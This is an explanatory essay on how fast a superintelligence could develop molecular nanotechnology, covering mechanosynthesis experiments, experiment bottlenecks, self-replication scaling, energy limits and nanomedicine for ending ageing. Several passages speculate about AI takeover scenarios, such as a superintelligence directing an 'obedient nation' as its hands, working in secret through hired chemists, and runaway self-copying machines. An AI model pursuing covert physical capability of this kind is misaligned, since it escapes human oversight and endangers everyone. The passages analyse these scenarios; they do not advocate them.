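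Microsoft Research has worked on accuracy instead of speed. Its Skala functional, announced in June 2025, uses a neural network for the unknown part of density functional theory. Its average error was 1.06 kilocalories per mole, or 0.046 electronvolts, on a standard test of the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms. Older functionals in common use have errors several times larger on this test. However, Skala was trained mostly on small molecules of light elements, so its accuracy may not carry over to germanium and carbon pressed against silicon.

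Errors of this size matter because reaction rates depend exponentially on the energy barrier. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier changes the predicted rate about fiftyfold.

### One tool, two simulated answers

The most-studied design for placing carbon on diamond shows how hard it can be to get a dependable answer from calculation. In *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2004), David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle examined a tool made of three fused adamantane cages. Two germanium atoms hold a pair of carbon atoms at its tip. The tool is supposed to press the pair onto a bare diamond surface and leave it there when it pulls away.

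Their density functional calculations suggested that the carbon pair would bond readily to the diamond surface, releasing about three electronvolts. Pulling the tool off and leaving the pair behind would take about five electronvolts, which a machine could supply. But the pull could also tear the pair back off the diamond, which would take roughly one electronvolt less.

The team then simulated the atoms in motion. The germanium tool delivered its carbon only one time in five, and a version with silicon in place of germanium never did. Mann and his colleagues judged the germanium tool's success rate too low for manufacturing but enough for a proof of concept. In a 2006 follow-up study with a more advanced simulation, the germanium tool delivered its carbon every time.

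Chance alone can't explain the difference. If the results came from only five runs, one success is compatible with a true success rate of about 4% to 62%, but not with a tool that always works. So the answer must have depended on how the researchers modelled the tool.

The later result is also surprising given the energies involved. If the tool withdrew slowly enough for the atoms to settle, an energy difference of one electronvolt would make it about 10¹⁷ times as likely to take the carbon back as to leave it behind at room temperature. A fast or well-chosen movement could still leave the carbon behind, because the bonds break in sequence and the first to break may decide the outcome. But then the designer has to calculate the whole movement correctly, not just the energies before and after.

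Only an experiment could have shown which simulation was right. Moriarty's team in Nottingham gave up on diamond before anyone could try the tool.

The 2004 study was more informative about hazards. It found that two of these tools would fuse if their tips met, and that one could pull hydrogen off another and disable itself. A designer can use these findings to keep the tools apart, even without knowing exactly how often a tool will work.

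### Two bonds too close to call

CBN's experiments are a second case, and this one has laboratory results. The germanium tool leaves its carbon pair on the silicon chip only if the pair's bond to germanium breaks before its bond to silicon.

Blue and colleagues calculated a strength of 5.213 electronvolts for the germanium bond and 5.184 for the silicon bond, a difference of 0.03. Cowie and colleagues found 5.200 and 5.139, a difference of 0.06. In both calculations, the silicon bond is very slightly weaker, which would suggest the tool should keep its carbon. Yet the tool placed its carbon correctly on the hydrogen-covered chip 93% of the time.

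It would be unfair to call this a failed prediction. The differences are about the size of Skala's average error on small molecules, and Blue and colleagues say that such close values complicate prediction. The teams also calculated the strengths for small stand-in molecules, not for the whole tool and chip. And a bond breaks when the pull on it exceeds the largest force it can resist, which depends on its stiffness as well as its energy.

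On bare silicon, the tool often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Three bonds of 2.18 to 2.59 electronvolts each hold that atom. Together they are stronger than the germanium-carbon bond, but if they break one at a time, each is less than half as strong as that bond. Bond strengths alone are therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

The tool left its carbon on bare silicon only about 54% of the time, so the team could aim for a specific structure only if building it took about five operations or fewer. At that rate, five operations in a row would all succeed about one time in twenty.

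Calculation guided the redesigned tool, in which carbon replaces the germanium atom. Blue and colleagues calculated that the new bond to the carbon pair had a strength of 5.488 electronvolts, about 0.3 more than the bond between carbon and the chip. They therefore expected the tool to favour removing silicon, as it did in all 163 trials.

This is a clear success for calculation, with two qualifications. Blue and colleagues credit the exchange of a single atom, but the shorter legs, meant to reduce the number of ways the tool could attach to the sample, may have helped too. They also already knew from experiments with the first tool that silicon atoms often came out, so the calculation helped them make a known outcome more likely rather than discover it.

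The redesign worked where the earlier prediction had been impossible, largely because an energy difference of 0.3 electronvolts is well above the likely error, while one of 0.03 or 0.06 is not. But a large difference isn't always enough. The diamond tool's energies differed by about one electronvolt, and the simulations still gave conflicting results because the outcome depended on the path the atoms took.

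Cowie and colleagues conclude that preparing the surface matters as much as choosing the tool. They believe that the germanium tool pulled a silicon atom out of the hydrogen-covered chip only once in 351 trials.

Their simulations also reproduce the four-atom chain they made and rank it at least two electronvolts more stable than the alternatives. But the researchers have not determined how the recurring wrong product forms.

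### Wide margins or repeated trials

Drexler also argues that wide safety margins can make up for imperfect calculation. In passages from *Radical Abundance* that a commenter quotes under *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, he writes that engineers, unlike scientists, try to avoid the unknown. He notes, for example, that nobody calculates the strength of a grade of steel from physical law. Engineers measure it, then make the bridge stronger than it needs to be. They can't predict the turbulence inside a water pipe either, but the water still reaches the tap.

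A superintelligence could take this approach much further than people can. It could search millions of possible reactions and keep only those that favor the wanted product by a wide margin. A reply to *Contra EY* similarly suggests that an AI designing proteins would avoid those that are hard to predict, and accept a more complicated design made of many simple pieces. CBN's improved tool is a small example of the method working.

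Drexler's own examples also show the limits of calculation. Engineers know how much extra strength a bridge needs because people have pulled steel bars apart and recorded the results. Without measurements, a designer has to guess the size of the errors as well as the answer. According to the essay on nanobots, a new circuit board often works the first time, but only because its chips are already extremely well studied. There is no comparable catalogue of well-studied parts for nanomachines.

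A designer also cannot leave a margin for an effect that nobody has thought of. One silicon surface, for example, has a repeating pattern that covers 49 times the expected area. Researchers noticed the pattern in 1959 but did not work out from measurements where the atoms were until 1985. Calculations confirmed the arrangement in 1992. A superintelligence with modern methods might well have predicted the arrangement, but it could not know how many similar surprises its methods still missed.

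The more separate predictions a design depends on, the less likely it is to work at the first attempt. In *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008), Freitas and Merkle used density functional theory to plan nine tools that could build diamond and more of the same tools. Their plan has 328 reaction steps, and they checked it against 354 unwanted side reactions. If each step independently has a 99% chance of going as calculated, the chance that all 328 do is about 4%. If each step has a 99.9% chance, it is about 72%.

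An AI could improve those odds by preparing several alternatives for each doubtful step, since only one of them has to work. The alternatives help much less if they all rely on the same faulty approximation, because they are then likely to fail together. One experiment can reveal the shared error and let the designer correct every prediction that depends on it. Similarly, Deng and colleagues found that training their potentials on even one additional calculation for the material in question removed much of the error.

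*Contra EY* concludes that a new technology needs long trial and error however clever its inventor is. Its evidence is mostly historical, such as the four years the Wright brothers took to build a working aeroplane. But the Wrights couldn't calculate the flow of air over a wing in any detail. Engineers now can, and they need fewer prototypes as a result. History supports the claim that inventors need feedback from the world, but it doesn't show how much feedback an inventor who could calculate far better would need.

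Supporters of the one-shot scenario may sound more certain than they are. The commenter who quoted Drexler shares many of Yudkowsky's intuitions, but would not want to bet at even odds, either way, on whether a superintelligence could design nanobots without first running experiments. He also suggests that an AI could build the experiments into its design, so that the first molecules would test many variants themselves. The laboratory and the AI would then need to exchange fewer messages, but the process would still be trial and error.

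Calculation is therefore likely to replace a large share of the experiments that human engineers would need, especially those that only weed out bad designs. It is unlikely to replace all of them, because a designer who never tests anything can't find out which of its approximations are wrong. The third premise holds in the weaker sense that more intelligence would greatly reduce the number of rounds of testing. But a forecast of days would be justified only if almost no rounds were needed or each round took only hours.

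## How long the laboratory work and the scaling up would take

If a superintelligence still has to run experiments, its timetable depends on how long they take. The physical work has two stages. The first is to build one working device, meaning here a machine that follows a program to build things and can copy itself. Slow experiments could prolong this stage for years. The second is to multiply the device until there are enough copies to make products of everyday size. How long that takes depends mainly on the replication time, which is the time a machine takes to copy itself once.

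### Experiments that have to wait for one another

A rough estimate for the first device is

time = number of successive rounds × length of each round.

A round consists of choosing, preparing and running an experiment, then reading the result. Rounds are successive if a researcher needs the result of one to plan the next. Two tests that could run at the same time in different microscopes count as one round.

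Three hundred successive rounds of experiments would take almost six years if each round took a week, or about ten months if each took a day, however fast the designer thinks. Human researchers who also spent a week thinking after each week-long experiment would need eleven and a half years.

| Successive rounds | A month each | A week each | A day each | An hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.5 years | 7 months | 1 month | 30 hours |
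| 300 | 25 years | 5.8 years | 10 months | 13 days |
| 3,000 | 250 years | 57 years | 8 years | 4 months |

Nobody knows which row is right. CBN's history suggests that 300 weeks isn't unreasonably long, since more than 400 weeks passed between the 2017 purchase that led to the company and its first preprint on mechanosynthesis. Part of that time presumably went into inventing a method that nobody will have to invent again, but nearly all the steps to a nanofactory still lie ahead.

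Adding laboratories would speed up only the work that can be done in parallel. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, the nine-tool plan by Freitas and Merkle consists of 65 reaction sequences. If each took two months to get working, one laboratory would need almost eleven years. Ten laboratories could finish in fourteen months if no sequence depended on another, but some sequences need tools that other sequences make.

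### Needing fewer rounds

Parallel tests can also shorten a chain of dependent steps, though with steeply diminishing returns. Suppose a reaction works at only one of a million settings of some quantity, such as how far to press the tool, and each test shows whether the right setting is higher or lower. One microscope can halve the range in each round of testing, so it needs twenty rounds. Nine microscopes can cut the range to a tenth in each round, so they need six. Reducing that to two rounds takes 999 microscopes.

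Better guesses also help, but they often save more money than time. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two of the company's AI models designed proteins to bind 15 targets, with overall success rates above 20%. At 20%, a laboratory needs to test 14 designs for a 95% chance that at least one works. At 1%, a good rate for a typical project around 2022, it needs to test 299. A laboratory that can test 299 designs at once finishes in one round at either success rate.

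But the success rate for individual targets ranged from 90% down to 0%, and a target at 0% needs another round and probably a new idea. A superintelligence would save the most time on problems like these, if it could solve on the first attempt what takes people four. It could also prepare in advance for several possible results, but only those it had thought of.

### Making each round shorter

In mechanosynthesis, the measurement itself can take less time than the preparation. Chemists typically need weeks to make a new tool molecule. Researchers then have to clean the surface, pump out the air, cool the microscope and get a usable tip.

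Moriarty told titotal that tips were a key problem in the Nottingham experiments on diamond. On silicon, his team could often restore a damaged tip on the spot with a voltage pulse, or by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back, which would have delayed even a cleverer theorist.

Rounds are shorter on the protein route. Bacteria can make a new protein overnight, although a laboratory that orders the gene from a supplier usually waits a week or more for it. Day-long rounds would need gene synthesis, protein production and testing in one building.

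AI can already do some of the analysis. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, analysed the raw instrument data from a chemical sample in under 25 minutes. The laboratory's own report came four days after the first measurement. These are Anthropic's figures. A chemist needs only 30 minutes to an hour to analyse a sample by hand, so Claude saved little working time, and most of the four days went on something other than analysis. An AI could save those days if it were ready when the data arrived and could start the next measurement itself, which requires an automated laboratory.

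### What AI does in laboratories now

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee have used AI to automate moving single molecules with an STM (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*). One program finds the molecules in the microscope's image. Another, trained by trial and reward, chooses the current, voltage and speed that will move a molecule to its target without damaging the tip.

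AZoNano reports that the system arranged 37 molecules into a honeycomb pattern on copper in 25 hours. It made about 900 attempts, or 24 per molecule. At roughly a minute each, the attempts took about 15 of the 25 hours. Pranger, Ramsauer and colleagues write in *Efficient and Safe Molecular Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Constraint Solving* that human experts spend months assembling structures by hand. Those structures may be larger, however.

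Part of the gain comes from longer hours. A person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a microscope that runs day and night does about four times as much at the same speed. Oak Ridge's system can't quite run unattended, because an operator still has to repair the tip occasionally. Its task is also easier than that of CBN's microscope, because it only slides molecules across a metal surface.

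Ordinary chemistry is further along. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Creating the lab of the future* describes a self-driving laboratory, where AI guides the work and a mobile robot carries samples between workstations, most of which have their own robots. The equipment mixes chemicals, heats some of the mixtures and sends the products to instruments for analysis. Such laboratories can greatly shorten rounds of experiments, as long as the next experiment uses equipment already in the room. If an AI invents a new kind of tool, somebody may first have to build a new kind of machine to make it.

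In biology, AI has sped up the search for things to test more than the tests themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* credited Claude with discovering the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system includes a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. The gene for this enzyme, found in viruses that infect bacteria, sits beside a repeating stretch of DNA similar to the one that led biologists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

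Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* gives the company's account of a search by some 950 AI agents. They searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. Anthropic says the same work would take an expert weeks or months. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments, and they haven't yet established what the system does. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

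Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the find was new. He says his unpublished research describes the same viral sequences. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he had used Claude extensively in that research. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), his group had worked on the system for four years and had been sharing its findings with Claude.

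The 21 hours is a fair measure of how long the discovery took only if nothing from those conversations influenced the agents. In that case, they would have found in a day something that specialists had spent years on. Either way, the agents' contribution was to notice a pattern in data that other people had already collected. Finding out what the enzymes do requires experiments, and Anthropic's scientists still have to wait for those.

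### Why mathematics has moved faster

AI has recently made much faster progress in mathematics, where researchers don't have to wait for experiments. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that specialise in Lean certified the proof as correct on 21 November.

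A program like Lean can check a short proof almost as soon as an AI has written it. If each check took a second, six weeks would allow 3.6 million successive rounds, compared with 42 in a laboratory that needs a day per round. A failed experiment can also blunt a tip or contaminate a surface, which a failed proof doesn't do.

The proof is strong evidence that AI can do difficult research very quickly when a computer can check the results. It is much weaker evidence about chemistry, where the nearest equivalent to Lean is a simulation that may be wrong. Some delays remain even in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, requires publication and then waits at least two years before it considers paying.

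### From a speck to a tonne

Suppose the experiments are over and one self-copying machine exists, weighing a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a gut bacterium. If every machine makes one copy in each replication time, the total mass keeps doubling. A tonne is 10¹⁸ times a trillionth of a gram, and

log₂(10¹⁸) ≈ 59.8,

so it takes about 60 doublings to get there. That means 60 hours if the replication time is an hour, and 60 days if it is a day. At Drexler's figure of 10,000 seconds, it would take about a week.

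The starting mass hardly matters, since a machine a thousand times lighter needs only ten more doublings. The total mass would also stay small for a long time. Thirty doublings, half the total, produce a milligram of machinery, and fifty produce a kilogram.

This assumes that every copy works. If only a fraction *f* of the copies work, the amount of working machinery grows by a factor of 1 + *f* in each replication time, instead of doubling. Making a tonne then takes 71 replication times if four copies in five work, as estimated earlier for Drexler's smallest assembler, and 435 if only one in ten works.

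Machines also break down. If each one makes ten copies before it fails, and fewer than one copy in ten works, the number of working machines eventually falls to zero. A crude first assembler could easily fall below that threshold, and its builders would then have to improve it. Going from a first device to a tonne in days or weeks therefore requires a machine that copies itself reliably, which is much harder to build than one that can make something once.

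People could also scale up without waiting for a machine that copies itself completely. Ordinary factories could make the hardest parts, and the machines could make the rest. The supply of factory-made parts would then limit how fast the number of machines could grow.

### Feedstock, power and heat

Doubling stops when the machines run short of material or power, or can't get rid of their heat. The Nanofactory Collaboration expects a nanofactory to need simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas, propane or acetylene, along with electricity and cooling. Methane, the main component of natural gas, is three-quarters carbon by mass, so making a tonne of diamond would take about 1.3 tonnes of methane, which an ordinary gas pipeline could supply.

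Doubling quickly would be harder for machines that took their carbon from the air. A cubic metre of air contains only about a fifth of a gram of carbon, as carbon dioxide, so a tonne of machinery would have to process about five million cubic metres to make another tonne. To double in an hour, it would need to take in about 1,400 cubic metres a second.

The standard reference on energy use is Freitas's 2000 paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. "Ecophagy" is his word for runaway self-copying machines consuming the living world. He assumed that the machines would use about 100 million joules per kilogram of material they converted. That is about twelve times the earlier estimate for a factory that wastes one electronvolt per atom, because these machines would first have to take living matter apart.

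On Freitas's figure, a tonne of machinery that doubles in an hour needs about 28 megawatts, which a small power station could provide. After twenty more doublings there would be a million tonnes, and doubling that in an hour would take 28 terawatts, more than the 20 or so that humanity uses for everything. At a doubling a day, the million tonnes would need 1.2 terawatts, about a third of the world's electricity. Growth would therefore have to slow long before the machines ran out of carbon.

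Nearly all of this energy ends up as heat. A kilogram doubling every hour would give off 28 kilowatts, about as much as ten electric kettles, so it would need a powerful cooling system that could grow with it.

Freitas calculated that machines replicating out of control, but slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C, would need about twenty months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would run hotter, which would make them easier to detect in time. Heat therefore limits a planet-wide disaster, but it is no obstacle to making the first tonne, which would release about as much heat as burning a few tonnes of coal.

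### The estimates side by side

In 2023 titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, nobody would build a Drexler-style nanofactory for at least 60 years, if ever. Past forecasts are good reason for caution. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and the Nanofactory Collaboration hoped for medical nanorobots, perhaps by the 2020s.

Some of the grounds for titotal's estimate have weakened since he made it. He wrote that depositing even one pair of carbon atoms had turned out to be too hard, but CBN has now done it many times, though on silicon rather than diamond. He was also extrapolating from a very small research effort. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued its members' time and equipment at about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007, and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010. A government or a large company could spend a thousand times as much,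 although extra money would help more with tests that can run in parallel than with tests that depend on earlier results.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to titotal that the right question was whether a million superintelligences could do the job in a few years or less, not how fast human research would go. He guessed that there was roughly a 50% chance of some very powerful technology resembling a nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance of one made of diamond-like material. Both thought it at least 95% likely that physics allows some self-copying technology more impressive than bacteria. They disagreed mostly about how long it would take to develop, and titotal added that he had no idea how impressive the best possible version would be.

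Kokotajlo reasoned that nobody knows how much more thought, computing and experiment the problem needs than it has had so far, so a forecaster should spread the probability over many powers of ten. A million superintelligences would cover several of those powers of ten, which would give them a fair chance of solving it.

This is a sensible way to treat the uncertainty, but the result depends on how much probability each power of ten gets. As an example, Kokotajlo suggested 5% for the first and 5% of what remains for each one after that. On those numbers, the chance of success reaches 50% only after about fourteen powers of ten. To reach 50% after three, each would need about 20% of what remains. Fourteen powers of ten is a factor of a hundred trillion. A million fast minds might well do that many times as much thinking as a few dozen part-time researchers did, but nobody could run that many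 times as many experiments in a few years.

titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck, and he saw a dilemma. If the AI employs people in laboratories, the work goes at a human pace. If it wants to do without them, people first have to build it an automated laboratory, which he thought would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo answered that people would serve only as the AI's hands, and that with an obedient nation to help, a specialised laboratory might take less than a year, or a couple of years at most.

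Anthropic's biology laboratory already works a little like this, with AI agents choosing leads and people doing the experiments. This is practical, but it doesn't make cells grow or microscopes cool any faster. Kokotajlo and titotal both admitted that their numbers were guesses. They also disagreed about how soon superintelligence would arrive, since Kokotajlo expected a million superintelligences by 2030 and titotal did not expect them in his lifetime.

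In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a general argument about what limits a superintelligence. He borrows a question from economics, asking how much extra intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. The limits he lists include how fast things happen in the outside world, the supply of data, the unpredictability of some complex systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, are already very clever but lack the data a bigger accelerator would provide.

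Amodei adds that AI will eventually find ways around many of these limits, for instance by inventing an experiment in a dish to replace a slower one in an animal. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, a tenfold speed-up. The same speed-up would cut titotal's 60 years to six. The comparison is rough because titotal's figure was a minimum and biology starts with thousands of working laboratories, while mechanosynthesis has very few. Still, it suggests that much of the gap between estimates of 60 years and a few years comes from different assumptions about who does the research.

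In 2022, Ben Snodin, a researcher who studied the strategic importance of nanotechnology, estimated a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive within a couple of decades without advanced AI. He called this a wild guess.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, deals mainly with scaling up. They expect AI to direct human workers at first. Next would come robot factories that can double their own number in about a year, and eventually nanotechnology. They argue, from biology and from how costs fall as industries gain experience, that tiny machines could eventually copy themselves in a few days or weeks.

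| Estimate | What it says | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Snodin, 2022 | 1–2% chance within a couple of decades | Human researchers, without transformative AI |
| titotal, 2023 | At least 60 years, if ever | Human researchers at the 2023 rate |
| Kokotajlo, 2023 | About 50% within a few years | A million superintelligences, with a cooperative nation as their hands |
| Amodei, 2024 | 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 (biology only) | Very capable AI, working through people and existing laboratories at first |
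| Davidson and Hadshar, 2025 | Replication eventually every few days or weeks | AI with human workers, then robots |

All of these estimates came before CBN's first results on mechanosynthesis. Those results should raise the low estimates somewhat, because they show that a few of the basic reactions work. They matter less for the estimate from Kokotajlo, who already assumed that a superintelligence would get past such early steps.

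If "quickly" means ten days, the formula for successive rounds gives ten day-long rounds or 240 hour-long ones, and no laboratory can make and test a new molecular tool in an hour. If it means three years, there is time for about 150 week-long rounds or 1,100 day-long ones. Three years might be enough for a superintelligence with willing owners, many laboratories and a good deal of automation, but probably not for one that had to work in secret through hired chemists.

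Scaling up has to fit into the same period. If the first machines copy themselves every three days, 60 doublings take six months. If each copy takes three weeks, at the slow end of what Davidson and Hadshar suggest, the doublings alone take almost three and a half years.

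## Ending ageing and extending life indefinitely

People use "immortality" to mean at least three things. The first is not ageing, which would keep someone as healthy as a young adult, though they could still die in a fire. The second is having medicine that can repair almost any injury, so that they would usually survive the fire too. The third is the literal meaning, never dying.

### How long people would live without ageing

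An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. In someone who didn't age, the risk would stay the same. If that constant risk is *h*, then

chance of surviving *t* years = e^(−*ht*).

The mean remaining lifespan is 1/*h* years, and half the people die within about 0.69/*h* years (the median). The table shows both figures for typical death rates in rich countries.

| What medicine achieves | Yearly risk of death | Mean remaining life | Median remaining life | Chance of another 1,000 years |
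|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts ageing at 90 | 15% | 6 years | 4 years | Practically none |
| Halts ageing at 70 | 2% | 50 years | 34 years | 1 in 600 million |
| Restores the health of a person in their early twenties | 0.07% | 1,400 years | 1,000 years | 50% |
| Also prevents nine in ten of the remaining deaths | 0.007% | 14,000 years | 10,000 years | 93% |

Halting ageing would do little for people who are already very old, because their death rate would stay as high as it is now. They need treatments that reverse ageing. Even then, accidents, violence and suicide would kill half of them within about a thousand years.

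Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the figure in the third row to ask how much danger from AI would be worth accepting. He puts the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 at 0.05–0.08% a year and takes 0.07%, which gives about 1,400 years. Without superintelligence, he assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. Suppose that superintelligence either kills everyone at once, with probability *x*, or makes everyone young again. Building it then raises life expectancy whenever

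(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever *x* is below about 97%. Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative, since a superintelligence could also prevent many accidents and infections.

The calculation assumes that a superintelligence could end ageing and would do so immediately. If rejuvenation took 20 years to arrive, about 39% of people would die waiting, at Bostrom's rate of one death per 40 years of life, but the acceptable risk would fall only to 95%. If medicine could add just 20 years to each life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The calculation also counts only people alive today. In the introduction to an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

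The 1,400-year mean also depends on the world staying as peaceful as rich countries have been in recent decades. An extra 0.1% annual risk of death from wars or other catastrophes would cut it to less than 600 years.

For literal immortality, the annual risk of death would have to keep falling fast enough, because at any constant risk, however low, everyone eventually dies. If the risk started at 0.07% a year and halved every century, all future risk would add up to about 0.1, and about 90% of people would never die. But no medicine could guarantee such a fall, because the risk of death also includes wars and the eventual death of the Sun.

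### Repairing cells one molecule at a time

Drexler proposes ending ageing with cell repair machines, devices about the size of bacteria or viruses that would enter cells and mend or replace damaged molecules. In *Engines of Creation*, he argues that nature already performs every operation these machines would need. White blood cells move through tissue, viruses enter cells, antibodies recognise particular molecules, digestive enzymes take molecules apart, and a dividing cell builds every kind of molecule it contains.

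A machine that repairs a damaged cell has to work out what is wrong, whereas a growing cell can follow a fixed program. In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, Drexler (1985) therefore proposes giving the machine a computer with roughly a gigabyte of memory and a volume of one cubic micrometre, about a thousandth that of a typical human cell. Much smaller devices would examine the damaged molecules by touch and send the results to this computer, which would look up what each molecule should be.

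The identification step is one of the more convincing parts of the plan. Ten amino acids in a row can form about ten trillion sequences, while all human proteins together contain only about eleven million amino acids. An undamaged stretch of ten would therefore usually be enough to identify a protein, except among closely related proteins that share long sequences.

Drexler also asks whether the machines would waste so much power that "the patient will roast". He answers that even the most extensive repairs can't take vastly more work than building a cell from scratch, which cells do routinely. A rough calculation supports him, provided the repair is slow. An adult contains about 28 kilograms of material other than water. Freitas's figure for machines that take living matter apart is 100 million joules per kilogram, so rebuilding all 28 kilograms would release 2.8 billion joules of heat.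 If the machines added 100 watts to the body's heat, which is less than a brisk walk adds, the job would take about eleven months. Most molecules in an old body are still sound, so a real repair should need much less energy.

It is harder to know what to repair, because biologists disagree about which molecular changes cause ageing and which only accompany it. A widely used list, published in 2023 by Carlos López-Otín and colleagues, has twelve "hallmarks", including DNA damage, misfolded proteins and exhausted stem cells. Drexler's approach avoids much of this dispute, because nobody needs to know which fault came first if a machine restores every part to its healthy state.

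A machine could repair a liver cell by returning it to a standard youthful pattern, since any healthy liver cell can serve as the model. But in the brain, some of the molecular changes that build up over a lifetime are memories. A machine that returned a 70-year-old's brain to a standard youthful pattern would erase those memories, and with them the person it was meant to save. The machine's designers would have to know how the brain stores memories before they could decide which changes to leave alone.

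### An artificial red blood cell

Freitas has produced the most detailed designs for medical nanorobots. His best-known device is the respirocyte, an artificial red blood cell he designed in 1995–96. *Respirocytes* (Freitas 2002) describes it as a diamond-like sphere one micrometre across, made of 18 billion atoms. It would hold up to 1.5 billion oxygen molecules at a thousand times atmospheric pressure. Rotors with pockets like those in Drexler's molecular gates would load oxygen in the lungs and release it in the tissues, while other rotors would carry carbon dioxide the opposite way. The device would burn glucose from the blood for power, and doctors would send it commands with ultrasound-like pressure pulses.

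An injection of about 5.6 cubic centimetres, half of it water, would contain 5.4 trillion respirocytes and could deliver as much oxygen as all the patient's natural red cells. The largest dose Freitas considers safe is about a litre, containing 954 trillion devices. He claims it would let a resting person go without breathing for 3.8 hours. The claim follows from the design, because the devices' tanks, when full, would hold a total of about 54 litres of oxygen at normal pressure. A resting adult uses about a quarter of a litre a minute, so this would last 3.6 hours.

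The safety claims need more scrutiny. Freitas correctly concludes that if a single respirocyte's power plants jammed on, the 7.3 trillionths of a watt it gave off would not even warm the device. But a faulty command could reach all of the respirocytes. In the largest dose, 954 trillion jammed devices would together produce about 7,000 watts, some seventy times the heat of a resting person. They would use up the glucose in the blood, only about five grams, in about eleven seconds. This would warm the patient by perhaps a third of a degree and leave almost no blood sugar, which quickly causes a coma.

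With so many machines in a patient, some would also fail constantly, even if each lasted for years. Freitas estimates from radiation damage that the average respirocyte would last about 20 years, which means about 1.5 million would fail every second in the largest dose. His design includes tenfold redundancy and a dormant state for failed devices, and doctors would filter out the dead ones, but these safeguards would have to work almost perfectly.

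The immune system is a further obstacle. Freitas reports that diamond-like surfaces were very compatible with the body in preliminary tests, though he adds that definitive data were lacking. But an inert surface may not be enough to keep a particle in the blood. In a long-used test of the immune system, physiologists inject fine carbon particles into laboratory animals, and scavenger cells in the liver and spleen usually remove them within minutes. Natural red cells last about four months because they carry surface molecules that those scavengers recognise, so a respirocyte would probably need similar molecules.

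### From carrying oxygen to reversing age

The respirocyte would not slow ageing. Its task is simple by the standards of nanomedicine, since it drifts with the blood and handles a few small molecules. In *Dechronification*, Freitas (2002) proposes to reverse ageing in three steps: remove accumulated toxins from every cell, replace damaged chromosomes, and repair any remaining structural damage.

For the second step, Freitas (2007) designed the "chromallocyte", a hypothetical robot that would crawl along the walls of small blood vessels, leave the bloodstream and reach a chosen cell. There it would replace the cell's chromosomes with manufactured copies that lack the originals' defects.

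A body has some three trillion cells with nuclei, so replacing all their chromosomes would take about twenty grams of DNA. A factory could work out the original sequence by comparing many of the patient's cells, because most mutations differ from cell to cell. Neurons and skin cells have the same genes, but different ones are active, partly because of chemical marks attached to the DNA and its packaging. The factory would also have to supply the right marks for every type of cell, and perhaps for individual neurons.

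In the summary of a 2010 chapter, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Summarizing the Use of Medical Nanorobotics in the Repair of Aging* (2011), Freitas writes that a complete solution to ageing will come once people have "control over all critical molecular events in the human body". That is almost certainly true, but most of what he needs to show is that such control is possible. Cheap and exact manufacture would supply the tools, though biologists or an AI would still have to find out which events are critical.

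### Whether biology could do it without nanomachines

No law of physics requires animals to age. The hydra, a small freshwater animal, shows no rise in its death rate with age in the laboratory, and egg and sperm cells come from cell lines that have continued for billions of years. Biological machinery can therefore maintain itself indefinitely. However, a hydra does so by constantly replacing its cells, which a human brain can't do without losing memories.

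Rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs, has the best record of any drug for extending life in animals. In 2025, researchers in Germany reported that combining it with the cancer drug trametinib lengthened the lives of mice by about 30%. The evidence in people is much weaker. In PEARL, a trial of low weekly doses of rapamycin published the same year, 114 people completed 48 weeks of treatment. The drug had no significant effect on belly fat, the main outcome. Women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain. The trial was too short and small to measure any effect on lifespan.

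A more ambitious approach is partial reprogramming. Switching on four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Switching on three of them for a limited time may restore some features of youth while the cell keeps its specialised job. In 2020, David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard and its collaborators reported that doing this in mice regrew damaged optic nerves and restored some sight.

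Researchers at the company Rejuvenate Bio reported in 2024 that delivering the three genes to very old mice more than doubled their median remaining life, from about 9 weeks to 18.5. The mice were already 124 weeks old, so the treatment lengthened their whole lives by only about 7%.
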